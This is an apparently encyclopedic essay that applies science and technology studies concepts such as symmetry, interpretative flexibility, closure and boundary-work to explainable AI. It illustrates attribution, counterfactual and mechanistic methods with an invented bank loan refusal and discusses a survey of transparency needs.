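# AI interpretability in science and technology studies: contested explanations and trust in automated systems

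## What science and technology studies asks, and what interpretability means

Science and technology studies (STS) is the study of how people produce scientific knowledge and machines, and how other people come to accept and use them. Its researchers are mostly sociologists, historians, philosophers and anthropologists. The field took shape in the 1960s and 1970s. Its researchers wrote mainly about science at first, then applied the same methods to technology in the 1980s. A typical study follows a dispute, such as whether a detector works, and records who took part, what each side counted as evidence and how the argument ended.

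Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a machine learning model produces its outputs. Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs derive their behaviour from data, and a model is the resulting program. Since about 2016, the research field that develops methods for making models understandable has been called explainable AI (XAI). An explanation of a model is also a claim that some people make and others accept or reject, so science and technology studies (STS) can examine it.

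### The symmetry principle

Much of the field's method goes back to the Science Studies Unit at the University of Edinburgh, where the philosopher David Bloor, the sociologist Barry Barnes and the historian Steven Shapin worked together as young lecturers. Bloor says in *Interview with David Bloor* (Briatte, 2007) that all three had scientific backgrounds and wanted to explain beliefs by their causes, as a scientist would explain anything else. He named the approach the Strong Programme and gave it four tenets, which Kusch quotes in full in *Scientific Realism and Social Epistemology*. An account of a belief should look for the belief's causes, social and otherwise. It should be impartial between truth and falsity, success and failure. It should be symmetrical, meaning that the same types of cause explain true and false beliefs. Sociologists should also be ready to apply these tenets to sociology.

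Symmetry was the provocative part. Earlier sociologists had tended to explain accepted theories by the evidence and to use social causes, such as prejudice, only to explain rejected ones.

A dispute between two early twentieth-century physicists shows the difference symmetry makes. Robert Millikan held that electric charge comes in a smallest unit, the charge of the electron, while Felix Ehrenhaft believed he had found smaller charges. Physicists sided with Millikan and still do. A historian who ignores symmetry will write that Millikan saw what was there and will look for bad habits only in Ehrenhaft. Symmetry requires asking what both men expected, how they set up their apparatus, and what they did with readings that did not fit. Bloor grants that electrons helped cause Millikan's belief in them, but he argues that they also acted on Ehrenhaft's apparatus and so cannot explain why the two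 men reached different conclusions.

Philosophers have attacked that last step. Kusch reports a counterexample from Tim Lewens, in which Jim enters a cave and sees Bigfoot while John sleeps outside. Nobody can explain why only Jim believes in Bigfoot without mentioning Bigfoot. Nick Tosh goes further and argues that explanations of true and false beliefs cannot be alike, because a fact can help to explain a true belief in it, but there is no such fact to explain a false one. Lewens's point looks correct for cases where one person encountered a part of the world that the other did not, and Barnes and Bloor had already allowed for such cases in 1982. The principle still works as a rule that researchers should not stop looking for a belief's causes because it turned out to be true. In an interview with Briatte, Bloor describes it as equal curiosity about true and false beliefs. He rejects the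 reading that they are equally valid, and points out that the principle presupposes a division of beliefs into true and false. The rule is easy to apply to explanation methods, since in many cases nobody has yet settled which of them are correct.

### Three claims in one phrase

"Socially constructed" can carry at least three different claims, and a good deal of the quarrelling about STS comes from running them together.

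One claim in science and technology studies is that people's beliefs about a thing have social causes. Shapin's 1979 study of phrenology, which Kusch retells, is an example. Phrenologists held that the mind consists of some 27 to 35 inborn faculties, each with its own organ in the brain, and that the shape of the skull shows their size. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh the doctrine appealed to a rising middle class. A longer list of faculties supported arguments for a greater variety of professions, and treating the brain as the organ of the mind weakened the old distinction between a governing "spirit" and a labouring "body". Shapin did not say that class interest was the only cause. The phrenologists also mapped the brain in detail, and they were the first to recognise that grey and white matter have distinct functions. So a belief can have social causes and be partly true. The philosopher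 David Papineau argues that social influences would discredit science only if they made its methods unreliable, and that the sociologists' case studies do not establish this.

A different claim is that the thing itself could have been otherwise. Hacking (1999), in *The Social Construction of What?*, treats this as the starting point of nearly all constructionist writing: the thing "is not determined by the nature of things; it is not inevitable." He adds that the claim has a point only where people take the thing for granted. Nobody writes a book on the social construction of the Federal Reserve, because everyone knows that people set it up. By the same test, there is no point in saying that a piece of explanation software is socially constructed, since programmers wrote it. The claim is worth making about an idea that looks natural, such as the idea that explaining a decision means ranking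 the inputs that went into it.

The claim that things could have gone otherwise is much harder to accept in the natural sciences. Andrew Pickering's *Constructing Quarks* argued that physicists could have developed an equally successful physics without quarks. Hacking says most scientists find this absurd, but he stresses that Pickering never denied that quarks exist.

The most radical claim is that there are no facts, only what groups agree on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalistic Approaches to Social Construction* (2008) gives a standard objection, which is that anyone who says every fact is only a matter of agreement must say the same of that statement, and so on without end. Many writers known as constructionists do not hold this view. Bloor rejects "anything goes", and Hacking observes that constructionists board aeroplanes and expect them to arrive. The radical claim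 also does not follow from the modest ones. The encyclopedia describes philosophers who take science to be a successful source of knowledge and who accept constructionist findings but reject the anti-realism.

Most STS work on interpretability needs to assume only that beliefs have social causes and that people could have built things differently. A trained model with fixed parameters and a fixed calculation gives the same score whoever runs it, which is hard to dispute. It is less obvious whether the model's arithmetic has a single correct description in human terms, and anyone who denies that it does needs an argument beyond those two assumptions.

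### Why a trained network is hard to read

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define a model as a fixed function *f*<sub>θ</sub> that turns an input *x* into a prediction *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*), where θ is the set of parameters, the numbers set by training. In a bank, *x* might be a loan application and *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) the estimated risk of default. Newton's law of gravity is also a model in this sense, with one constant to measure. Gambhir and colleagues argue that machine-learned models differ from such classical models only in size and details of form.

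A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result on. Training starts from roughly random weights and adjusts them over many examples to reduce the network's errors. Engineers choose the layers and the procedure for adjusting the weights, but not the rule the network learns. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." A large language model may have many billions of weights, too many for a person to read through, and a single weight rarely means anything. One concept typically spreads over many units, and one unit typically takes part in several unrelated concepts, which researchers call polysemanticity. Someone can therefore have the complete list of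 weights and still have no idea why the network gave a particular answer.

Broadly, an engineer can either build a model simple enough to understand from the start, which Gambhir and colleagues call intrinsic interpretability, or analyse a finished model, which is the post-hoc approach. Gambhir and colleagues also separate interpretability, which concerns a model's structure, from explainability, which concerns whether someone can connect that structure to existing knowledge of the subject. They concede that physicists often use the two words interchangeably, along with others such as "transparency" and "trustworthiness", and that whether their definitions are good ones is still an open question.

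### One loan refusal, seen through different methods

In an invented case, a bank's model estimates a 34 per cent chance that an applicant will default, and the bank refuses anyone above 20 per cent. The applicant has missed two payments, owes 12,000 euros, has held her job for eight months and earns slightly more than the average customer. She asks why the bank refused her.

If the bank uses a model simple enough to read directly, the model's rule explains the decision. For example, the bank might use a shallow decision tree to refuse anyone who has missed more than one payment and has debts above a third of their income. The applicant can follow that rule and check it against her own records. This holds only if the bank uses the tree to make the decision. If it decides with a neural network and shows customers a tree fitted to imitate the network, the tree is a post-hoc explanation and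 may be a poor imitation in her case.

A **feature attribution** assigns a number to each input. Two methods are especially well known. LIME, which dates from 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs them through the model, and fits a simple formula to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. From it she learns which inputs the score responds to among people much like her. SHAP, from 2017, starts from a baseline, usually the average prediction, and shares out the gap between that average and her own score:

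*f*(*x*) = φ<sub>0</sub> + φ<sub>1</sub> + φ<sub>2</sub> + … + φ<sub>n</sub>

Here φ<sub>0</sub> is the baseline and every other φ is one input's share. In principle, the method finds these shares by adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change each input makes. Suppose the average applicant scores 12 per cent. The missed payments might then add 13 points, the debt 7 and the short employment 4, while her income takes off 2, which brings the total to 34. These figures account for the difference between her score and the average applicant's. They could change if the baseline were, say, the average for approved applicants, even if the model stayed the same.

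A **saliency map** shows where a small change in the input would change the output most. Researchers use it mainly on images, as a heat map over the pixels. If the bank's model reads a scanned bank statement, the map might highlight an overdraft. The same calculation on a table of figures can mislead if read as an attribution. If the score levels off after the second missed payment, its sensitivity to missed payments beyond that point is close to zero, even though SHAP gave them the largest share.

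A **counterfactual** is a version of a rejected application, changed as little as possible, that the model would have approved. For example, an applicant might have got the loan if her debts had been 7,000 euros. That gives her something to act on, but it doesn't show how the model weighs debt against everything else. There are usually several counterfactuals, and some are useless to her because they depend on things she can't change, such as a payment she has already missed.

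A **mechanistic account** describes the computation inside the network. Barez and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Its practitioners look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something a person can name, and for circuits, which are groups of connected features that carry out part of the computation. An analyst at the bank might find a pattern that becomes active for people with irregular earnings, although the form has no question about them. The analyst could trace how the pattern affects the score, then suppress it and see whether the estimated risk falls. This would be very useful to an engineer or an auditor, but probably much less useful to the applicant.

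Finally, the bank may have given her file to a large language model that produces **written reasoning** before its verdict. The reasoning might cite two missed payments and a short employment record, then conclude that she is high risk. This explanation reads most like the reasons a loan officer would give. But the text is also an output of the model, and it takes separate evidence to establish its faithfulness, meaning whether it matches the computation that led to the refusal.

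### Two senses of "black box"

Machine-learning researchers call a system a black box when people cannot see how it works. The obstacle may be secrecy, and Gambhir and colleagues apply the term to proprietary language models whose internal workings users cannot inspect. A network can also be a black box because it is too complex to understand, even when all its weights are public.

STS uses "black box" in another sense, which comes from the French sociologist Bruno Latour's book *Science in Action* (1987). For Latour, a black box is a fact or machine so widely accepted that people rely on it without asking how it was made, and care only about its inputs and outputs. They no longer see the disputes and discarded alternatives behind it. The box stays closed because it works well enough and reopening it would take a great deal of effort.

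A system can be a black box in one sense but not the other. A bank's old points-based scorecard may fit on one sheet of paper that anyone can read, yet for twenty years no one has asked why eight months in a job should lose an applicant forty points. The scorecard is a black box in Latour's sense but not in the computer scientist's. The reverse is true of a new neural network that regulators, customers and the bank's own staff are all arguing about. An explanation method can also become a black box in Latour's sense, once analysts routinely paste its charts into reports.

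XAI as a whole has not reached that point. In *The explainability of AI in the era of deep learning*, published by France's data protection authority, Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025) write that no XAI method has achieved consensus after more than ten years of research. Part of the reason is that the methods answer different questions. The refused applicant could receive half a dozen answers, each correct for its own question, and even two attribution methods may rank her inputs differently. STS researchers use the term interpretative flexibility when groups see different things in one artefact, as they can with the loan model. Somebody still has to decide which answer counts as the explanation of her refusal, and it is not obvious who that should be, or why she or the bank should rely on that answer.

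## Interpretative flexibility and closure, applied to explainability

A bank, its regulator and a refused applicant may each want a different explanation of the same loan model, and one kind of explanation will probably become standard eventually. The social construction of technology (SCOT) is an approach to studying how such differences are settled. Pinch and Bijker (1984) developed it in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* through the history of the bicycle, using a method that sociologists had developed for scientific controversies. The researcher shows that people could interpret the same finding or machine in more than one way, traces how the disagreement ended, and connects the outcome to the wider society. Pinch and Bijker said little about the last step, and most of their critics have attacked them for that.

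### The high-wheeler and the air tyre

Around 1880 the ordinary bicycle had pedals fixed to a huge front wheel, with a small wheel trailing behind. One turn of the pedals turned the front wheel once, so a rider pedalling at a given rate could go faster only with a bigger wheel. Each turn carried a 40-inch wheel about 3.2 metres and a 56-inch wheel, the size on the Rudge Ordinary of 1892, about 4.5 metres. The rider sat almost directly above the centre of the wheel, and he usually went over the handlebar if it hit a brick.

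Sporting cyclists, whom one source describes as "young men of means and nerve", liked the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and took courage to ride. Many women and older men saw it mainly as dangerous. Pinch and Bijker call each of these a relevant social group, meaning people, organised or not, who attach the same meaning to an artefact. Opponents count as well as users. A clergyman who toured by bicycle complained that people threw stones at him and pushed sticks into his wheels. If members of a group turn out to see the artefact differently, the researcher should split the group. Custom kept women off the high-wheeler and on tricycles. In 1885 a magazine told a young lady that riding a bicycle was not sinful in itself, and might be excusable if she had no other way of getting to church. Pinch and Bijker treat women cyclists as a separate group because of this custom.

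A group's view of an artefact determines what the group regards as a problem, and engineers design for that problem. Builders who wanted speed made the front wheel larger, while those who wanted safety lowered it, moved the saddle back and sloped the fork. The safety changes led to machines such as the Xtraordinary (1878) and Lawson's Bicyclette (1879). Pinch and Bijker conclude that there were two high-wheelers, a "macho machine" and an "unsafe machine", and that each led to different later designs. They also warn against interpreting early designs in light of what came later. Lawson's Bicyclette looks like the ancestor of the modern bicycle, but it failed commercially, while manufacturers were selling some of the designs that later histories treat as oddities.

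The air tyre divided people in a different way. John Dunlop and its other promoters offered it as a cure for vibration, which was a nuisance on bicycles with small wheels. Sporting cyclists on high-wheelers did not consider vibration a problem. Most engineers expected the tyre to be hard to keep inflated and heard that it slipped on muddy roads, and the public thought it looked ridiculous. When a racing bicycle fitted with air tyres came onto the track, the crowd laughed, but they stopped when it outpaced every rival. Soon no serious racer would compete on anything else.

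### How a dispute closes

Closure is the end of a dispute over what an artefact is or whether it works. Pinch and Bijker describe the air tyre as a case of **closure by redefinition of the problem**. Its promoters never persuaded sporting cyclists that vibration mattered, but the cyclists accepted the tyre because it solved a different problem, how to go as fast as possible. Pinch and Bijker add that this outcome was not inevitable, since people could have argued that speed isn't what matters most in a bicycle, or that a race track is a poor test of how a bicycle performs on the road.

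They are right about the choice of test, but if the tyre had been slower, no redefinition would have sold it to racers. The episode fits the more modest constructionist claims well, because people decided which property counted but not whether the tyre had it.

In **rhetorical closure**, someone announces that the problem no longer exists. Advertisements for the Facile bicycle promised "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that its height and the rider's forward position were still hazardous. The scientific version is a supposedly decisive result that convinces the wider community more than the specialists. In 1967 the physicist Robert Dicke reported that the Sun is slightly wider at its equator than from pole to pole, which threatened one of the main pieces of evidence for Einstein's theory of gravity. By 1974 other physicists had published eighteen major theoretical papers against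 him. Henry Hill then remeasured the Sun's shape and contradicted Dicke. After that, people cited Hill whenever the subject came up, and according to Pinch and Bijker nobody explored possible loopholes in his experiment.

Both kinds of closure could occur with explanation methods. A software vendor who adds a chart of input scores to a loan system and advertises the system as "explainable" is attempting rhetorical closure, as the makers of the Facile did. Researchers would be redefining the problem if they stopped checking whether a chart matches the model's computation and asked only whether customers found it helpful. A method that had failed at the old task might then do well at the new one. Legislators can also close a dispute by writing one meaning into law.

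Stabilisation, the process by which an artefact settles into one form, is a matter of degree. According to Rosen's summary in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, the safety bicycle took nineteen years to settle into its now-familiar form, with low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond frame and air tyres. Manufacturers were still selling sprung frames in 1896, although the air tyre had largely won by then. Pinch and Bijker suggest tracing stabilisation through language. Scientists might first write that experiments "claim to show" something, later that experiments show it, and finally just that it exists. An auditor could look for the same change in a bank's files, from "the attribution method suggests that missed payments raised the score" to "we refused her because of missed payments". Pinch and Bijker admit that the measure is rough, because wording also depends on whether the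 text is a research paper, a patent or a handbook.

### Technological frames

The 1984 account does not explain why members of a group go on seeing an artefact in the same way. Bijker addressed this in *Of Bicycles, Bakelites, and Bulbs* (1995) with the idea of a **technological frame**. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, describe it as the shared way of thinking that defines a relevant social group. It can include the group's goals, the problems it considers central, its theories, rules of thumb and testing procedures, and the artefacts it treats as models. They compare it to what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called a paradigm, the assumptions and model solutions that guide a science in its settled periods. A frame makes some approaches easy for members of the group to take and makes others hard for them to see.

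Testing procedures are probably the most useful item on that list for studying explanations. A team that tests explanations by deleting the inputs they highlight and measuring the change in the model's output will come to favour explanations that do well on that test, while a team that asks customers which explanation they prefer will favour readable ones. Each team can then cite its own results as evidence that its explanations work.

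### Weak and strong flexibility

The depth of such differences matters. The sociologist Michael Mulkay, whom Pinch and Bijker quote, remarked that it is easy to show that television means different things in different settings, but much harder to show that what counts as a "working television set" also depends on the setting. The easy claim can be called weak flexibility, in which groups value different things about an artefact but agree on how well it works. In strong flexibility, they disagree about whether it works at all. Pinch and Bijker say their bicycle study supports the harder claim, and they call the differences between groups "radical" because the groups' interpretations led to different machines.

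The high-wheeler is weaker evidence for this than they suggest. Young and older men agreed that it was fast and that it threw people off. A former enthusiast they quote acknowledges that only fairly young and athletic men could ride it. The groups wanted different machines because they disagreed about whether the risk was worth taking, so weak flexibility was enough to produce two lines of design. The air tyre is a better example of strong flexibility, because engineers doubted that it could work on a real road.

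Pinch and Bijker's clearest case comes from physics. Hill claimed to have detected oscillations of the Sun, but several groups using other techniques found none. Comparing the techniques required assumptions about the physics of the Sun's visible surface. Hill replied that all the measurements were correct and the assumptions were wrong, so the other instruments would not have picked up his oscillations. His critics thought quite ordinary assumptions were enough to rule out the oscillations. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether the instruments worked, because they disagreed about what the instruments could detect.

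Suppose the bank gives its refused applicant a SHAP chart showing how much each input contributed to her score. The compliance officer files the chart as the explanation of the refusal. An engineer replies that it only compares her with an average customer and doesn't explain how the model reached its score. The applicant can't do anything with it. The flexibility is weak if all three would agree on what the chart is good for and merely need different things, and strong if the officer and the engineer disagree over whether it explains the decision at all. In the strong case, they disagree about the standard an explanation has to meet, though they may still agree on the arithmetic, since either can check that the contributions add up. If another method ranks the inputs differently, a defender of the chart can also give Hill's reply that both methods are correct and the comparison assumes something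 false. Sometimes that will be true, for instance when the methods start from different baselines.

### The argument against one early definition

Ehsan and Riedl, computer scientists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, apply the bicycle story to the word "explainability" in *Social Construction of XAI* (2022). They were replying to colleagues frustrated that XAI has no agreed definition of its central term. They argue that XAI's research communities have different standards of knowledge and therefore build and evaluate different explanations, and that forcing one definition on all of them now would do harm. Two earlier critiques are useful tests of this argument. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher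 Maya Krishnan argued that the concept is unclear and that people can mostly get what they want from it by other means.

Ehsan and Riedl treat researchers in language processing and in computer vision as two relevant social groups with different ways of knowing. Lipton had described similar variety, but more critically. He argued that researchers' reasons for wanting interpretability, such as trust or fairness, were diverse and sometimes in conflict, and so were the properties they had in mind. This is a problem for a SCOT analysis because members of a relevant social group must share a meaning. If the meaning changes from one vision paper to the next, or the papers never state it, the vision community is not a relevant social group for explainability. The physicists who use "interpretability", "explainability" and "transparency" interchangeably, as Gambhir and colleagues report, fit Lipton's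 account better than Ehsan and Riedl's. Researchers could settle the point by interviewing people within one community to see whether they agree, but Ehsan and Riedl offer no such evidence.

They do give an example of different standards leading to different explanations. In language processing, an explanation is often text that justifies an answer, while in computer vision it may be a saliency map. The two fields also evaluate their explanations differently. But a short text and a heat map suit different materials, and a vision researcher could accept both without contradiction. The example therefore supports weak flexibility but doesn't settle whether the strong kind exists. Krishnan's argument also casts doubt on how much the variety matters. If a regulator wants to know whether a loan model discriminates, an analyst can compare error rates and refusals across groups of applicants without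 anyone agreeing on what an explanation is. The variety matters only where people want understanding for its own sake, or can't get what they need without that understanding.

The claim that an early definition would do harm has the least support. Ehsan and Riedl say that it would stifle innovation, and that recent work on explanations for non-experts in AI would have had no room to grow if the field had settled its terms when developers were its main audience. This is plausible, because a definition written then might well have mentioned only developers, but it is still a guess about what would have happened. The history of the bicycle can't confirm it, since nobody tried to impose a definition of the bicycle in 1880. Ehsan and Riedl also point out that AI research has come a long way without agreeing on what intelligence is. But it did so partly by scoring programs on narrower tasks, and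 explanation has few scores that everyone accepts.

Lipton's position is closer to Ehsan and Riedl's than their papers' titles suggest. Lipton split the term into several properties, such as whether a person can work through the whole model by hand and whether each of its parts has an intuitive meaning, rather than proposing a single definition. Ehsan and Riedl deny that "anything goes" and ask authors to say exactly what they mean by explainability and how it serves the field's shared aim of making AI systems easy to understand. Krishnan's position is harder to reconcile with theirs. If she is right, the field could drop the word and lose little, and the number of definitions would hardly matter. Her proposal would itself be a closure by redefinition, replacing the question of whether people can understand a model with the question of whether it is accurate and fair.

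The bicycle case also differs from the use Ehsan and Riedl make of it. Pinch and Bijker wrote about a machine, which stabilised when one design took over the market and the race track, without any agreement on what the word "bicycle" meant. Explanation could close in the same way. If one attribution method became the default in the software that banks buy, its charts would become the standard form of explanation, whatever researchers thought of the definition. Warnings against premature closure should probably cover default settings as well as definitions. Researchers have also argued over single words, including "mechanistic", partly because a word can determine whose work belongs to a field.

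### A survey of users, builders and policymakers

Much of this debate has gone on without asking the groups themselves. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed them about transparency in generative AI, a broader topic than explanation. They publicly registered their survey plan in advance and ran the survey from October 2025 to April 2026. The 400 respondents were 250 end-users, 94 builders (people who develop AI or put it into products) and 56 policymakers. They also held a focus group, for which they selected 20 end-users from the survey respondents who had volunteered.

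Respondents rated the importance of thirteen features, including source citations, plain-language explanations, confidence indicators, independent audits and privacy policies. They also reported whether each was available in the AI tool they had used most recently or used regularly. Smith and colleagues calculated a gap for each feature by converting the importance ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracting the percentage of people who reported that the feature was available. For privacy information, end-users' importance score was about 91 and 66 per cent reported that it was available, a gap of 25. Among builders, 80 per cent reported that it was available, and the gap was 7.

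| Smith and colleagues' results | End-users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average importance of the thirteen features (0–100) | 81.9 | 83.7 | 83.2 |
| Average reported availability (%) | 46.9 | 65.1 | 60.2 |
| Current practice reflects their needs "very well" (%) | 28 | 53 | 49 |
| Know of or have used system cards (%) | 29 | 73 | 68 |

System cards are public documents in which a developer describes a system, its tests and its known risks. The groups gave the features almost the same importance overall, so their gaps differ because they have different beliefs about what is available.

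Their aims were also similar. When asked what matters most in using AI tools, all three groups most often chose accuracy and the protection of personal data. But end-users cared more than the others about accuracy, builders cared more than end-users about understanding how the system works, and policymakers cared more than the others about knowing when AI had produced something. One focus-group participant wanted sources "so that we can make sure that the information is accurate". This supports Krishnan's view that people want transparency mainly as a means to other things.

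These results give little evidence that the three groups have quite different ideas of transparency. But the respondents chose their goals from fixed lists, with two choices each, and rated features that the researchers had selected, so a group with an unusual idea of transparency could not have expressed it in those questions. The focus group gave people more freedom and produced similar themes, but only among end-users.

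The results are less informative about strong flexibility, which concerns whether people agree that a given thing works. Smith and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the differences in reported availability. Some people may lack access to a feature, some may have it but not find it, and some may find it but decide it doesn't meet their need. Groups disagree about whether the same thing works only in the last case, and the survey can't distinguish the three. Respondents also answered about their own tools, so a builder and an end-user may have been describing different products. A better test would show both the same privacy notice and ask whether it makes clear what happens to their data.

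Smith and colleagues also gave people short scenarios and asked them to choose the three most useful kinds of transparency in each. When the question was about the location of the magnetic north pole, 12 per cent of end-users chose a statement of what the system should not be used for, compared with 44 per cent when it was about a headache that had lasted four hours. The same people wanted different things for different tasks, which fits poorly with a theory that defines a group by one shared meaning. Among builders, the share who picked at least one form of oversight, such as audits or documentation, rose from 56 to 77 per cent when they had to choose a model for a product. Some of that rise may be because the builders' version of the list left out two of the options aimed at users.

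In the north-pole scenario, 74 per cent of all respondents ranked the plain-language explanation among their top three. It was written as if by the chatbot, which claimed to have reviewed several sources and chosen the answer with the strongest scientific consensus. Respondents could not check this claim, so the figure measures demand for such explanations, not their faithfulness.

The sample is also a reason for caution. The respondents lived in 27 countries, but 144 were in the United States and 126 in South Africa, and only 12 came from the poorest group of countries in the study. All of them spoke English, and about two-thirds were under 35. According to the main text, most of the builders joined through Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants, but according to the appendix, most came through the researchers' professional contacts. If the appendix is right, the builders may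 know more about transparency documents than builders in general. The paper also gives their average gap as 17 points in one place and 19.4 in another, though both are well below the end-users' 35. The availability figures leave out everyone who answered "I don't know", and 121 people could not say whether independent audits existed.

### Power, and the people nobody counts

Smith and colleagues read the gap between end-users and builders as a sign of power, since builders have more say over which features get made and in what form. They were responding to an old criticism of SCOT. In *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993), the political theorist Langdon Winner objected that SCOT treats society as a set of interest groups bargaining with one another and gives too little attention to people who never get to bargain. Klein and Kleinman develop the criticism. They argue that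 SCOT's diagrams place the relevant social groups around the artefact as equals, and that the theory assumes all of them are present. They also complain that Bijker describes closure as consensus without explaining how the consensus came about or why one group's meaning won. He mentions that the Edison Company's patents gave it a strong position in electric lighting, but doesn't ask why some companies can defend a patent and others can't.

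Klein and Kleinman want researchers to study structures, meaning the formal and informal rules that give some people more resources and options than others. For the loan model, these would include trade-secret law, the bank's contract with its software supplier, and the bank's ability to run the model a thousand times while the applicant gets one answer. These structures can explain why the bank's preferred form of explanation becomes the usual one even if nobody was persuaded it was best.

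Klein and Kleinman's objection to the method is just as serious. To find the relevant groups, Bijker recommends interviewing a few participants, asking them who else matters, and continuing until no new names come up. This leaves out anyone the participants overlook. Klein and Kleinman point out that the method produced two different histories of the bicycle. The main actors in the earlier account are groups of potential riders, while manufacturers, Parliament and advertising matter much more in Bijker's book.

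Defenders of SCOT have conceded part of this. Pinch joined in the criticism, and a 1996 study he wrote with Ronald Kline examines how gender roles shaped the use of cars in rural America, where men converted them into mobile power sources and custom kept women out of the redesign. Bijker's concept of the technological frame was also partly an answer, since a frame limits what its members can do, and late in his book he connects it to an account of power. On missing groups, he replies that researchers must use their judgement, and that his concepts are meant to help them notice things, not to be followed as a recipe. Klein and Kleinman find the treatment of power late and vague. They add that if the concepts are only aids, researchers may as well start from other ones, including categories of class or market position that the participants don't use themselves. Their reply seems fair. SCOT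 is still good at showing that a design had rivals, but it needs help explaining why one of them won.

The same demand applies to Smith and colleagues, whose results fit an account based on power but also a simpler one, in which builders know where to look. Policymakers don't build these systems, yet they report nearly as much availability as builders do, and most of them know about system cards. That could reflect their influence or just their familiarity with the documents. Smith and colleagues recorded each respondent's coding and AI expertise, so comparing end-users and builders with similar expertise could help separate the two accounts, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. Direct evidence of power would have to come from inside the companies, for example from records of whose requests became features.

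Neither the survey nor Ehsan and Riedl's main example includes the refused loan applicant. Ehsan and Riedl mention non-experts, but both groups they analyse are researchers. Smith and colleagues' end-users had to use generative AI, which leaves out anyone whom a system only assesses. Pinch and Bijker's definition of a relevant social group can also exclude the applicant, because its first test is whether the artefact means anything to the group's members, and an applicant who doesn't know that a model scored her attaches no meaning to it. The women who stayed off high-wheelers, by contrast, knew that bicycles existed, and one of them wrote to a magazine. A researcher would have to start from the bank's list of refusals to find the applicant, because asking the participants who else matters may never lead to her.

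## How researchers drew the boundaries of explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability

Researchers have a say in which methods count as explanations, but a refused loan applicant does not. Researchers also argue over which work belongs to which field. Explainable AI (XAI) grew up around a military research programme and included almost anyone who worked on explanations. Mechanistic interpretability began with a few people who wanted to distance their work from methods they distrusted. They later came into conflict with researchers who had been doing similar work for years.

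### Boundary-work and epistemic culture

Philosophers have long looked for a feature that separates science from other activities, such as Karl Popper's requirement that evidence could in principle refute a scientific theory. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, treats the separation as a practical problem that scientists solve for themselves. He defines **boundary-work** as attributing selected characteristics, such as particular methods or values, to science to set up a social boundary that marks other activities as "non-science". Scientists who succeed gain authority, jobs and funding, deny them to rivals, and protect their research from political interference.

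One of Gieryn's examples is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in London when Britain had few paid posts for scientists. One obstacle was the Church, which still had authority over natural events. The government could ask for a national day of prayer against cattle plague or cholera, and the clergy could take the credit if things improved. Tyndall supported a proposal that the nation pray for the patients of a single hospital so that someone could compare death rates before and after, but nobody ran the experiment. Engineers were another obstacle, because many Britons believed that self-taught mechanics had built the steam engine and the telegraph without help from science. Appealing to experiment distinguished scientists from the clergy but not from mechanics, who also learned by trying things. Gieryn concludes that scientists present science as empirical or theoretical,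 pure or applied, depending on which description works best against the rival they face.

Boundary-work doesn't have to be dishonest. Tyndall may have believed everything he said, and the hospital comparison would have been a real test. We can recognise boundary-work when people describe their field differently depending on the rival. Gieryn wrote about science and non-science, so applying his idea to two neighbouring research fields extends it a little, although authority and money are at stake there too.

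**Epistemic culture** is about how people work, whatever they say about their field. In *Alignment Work and Epistemic Cultures*, Kruse and Silvast quote sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina's 1999 definition: "cultures that create and warrant knowledge". Knorr Cetina had done fieldwork in molecular biology and high-energy physics laboratories to learn how each field puts together its "machineries" of instruments, methods and procedures. With different machinery, a field would have produced different knowledge. She also hoped to say something about modern society as a whole, but Kruse and Silvast report that critics objected to this "grand diagnosis" and that few researchers have used it. Researchers have made more use of the narrower idea about individual fields, mostly to study why specialists from different fields find it hard to share data or results.

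Explainable AI (XAI) was, roughly, a shared name for quite different ways of working. Critics of mechanistic interpretability say its founders insisted on a separate name even though they used much the same methods as other researchers.

### Explainable AI and the demand from outside

Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025), in *Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science?*, analysed more than 16,000 publications from the search engine Semantic Scholar. They found that terms such as "explainable AI" suddenly became common from 2016 and gradually replaced "interpretability". The change largely coincided with the Explainable AI programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. They date the programme to 2015, although *The field of explainable AI* (2024), a conference abstract by the same researchers, gives 2016. DARPA wanted the people who operate neural networks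 to be able to understand, trust and manage them, without any loss of performance. Highly cited papers soon gave other reasons for the research, including user acceptance, fairness and the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR.

Other counts confirm the growth but give a mixed picture of the vocabulary. Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, collected 5,199 papers up to the end of 2022 and also found authors converging on shared keywords. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched a different database, Web of Science, where "explainable artificial intelligence" took off only in 2018. In the same database, publications on "interpretable machine learning" rose from 4 in 2014 to 960 in 2024, so the older word remained in use. Keyword counts also can't separate new research from old research under a new name, and Jacovi notes that the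 terminology is much more recent than the work. DARPA's programme probably helped to make the name popular, but the timing does not show that it created the demand, because deep learning was becoming dominant in AI in the same years and the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016.

Berkouk and colleagues also found that review articles make up at least five times as large a share of publications in XAI as in comparable computer-science topics, and that medicine is the second most productive discipline in XAI. The reviews' authors propose competing classifications of the methods, and Berkouk and colleagues think the reviews serve mainly as guides for outsiders, such as companies and regulators. Newcomers may also write reviews to learn the field, and medicine's strong tradition of review articles may contribute to the high share. Checking who cites the reviews would help decide between these explanations.

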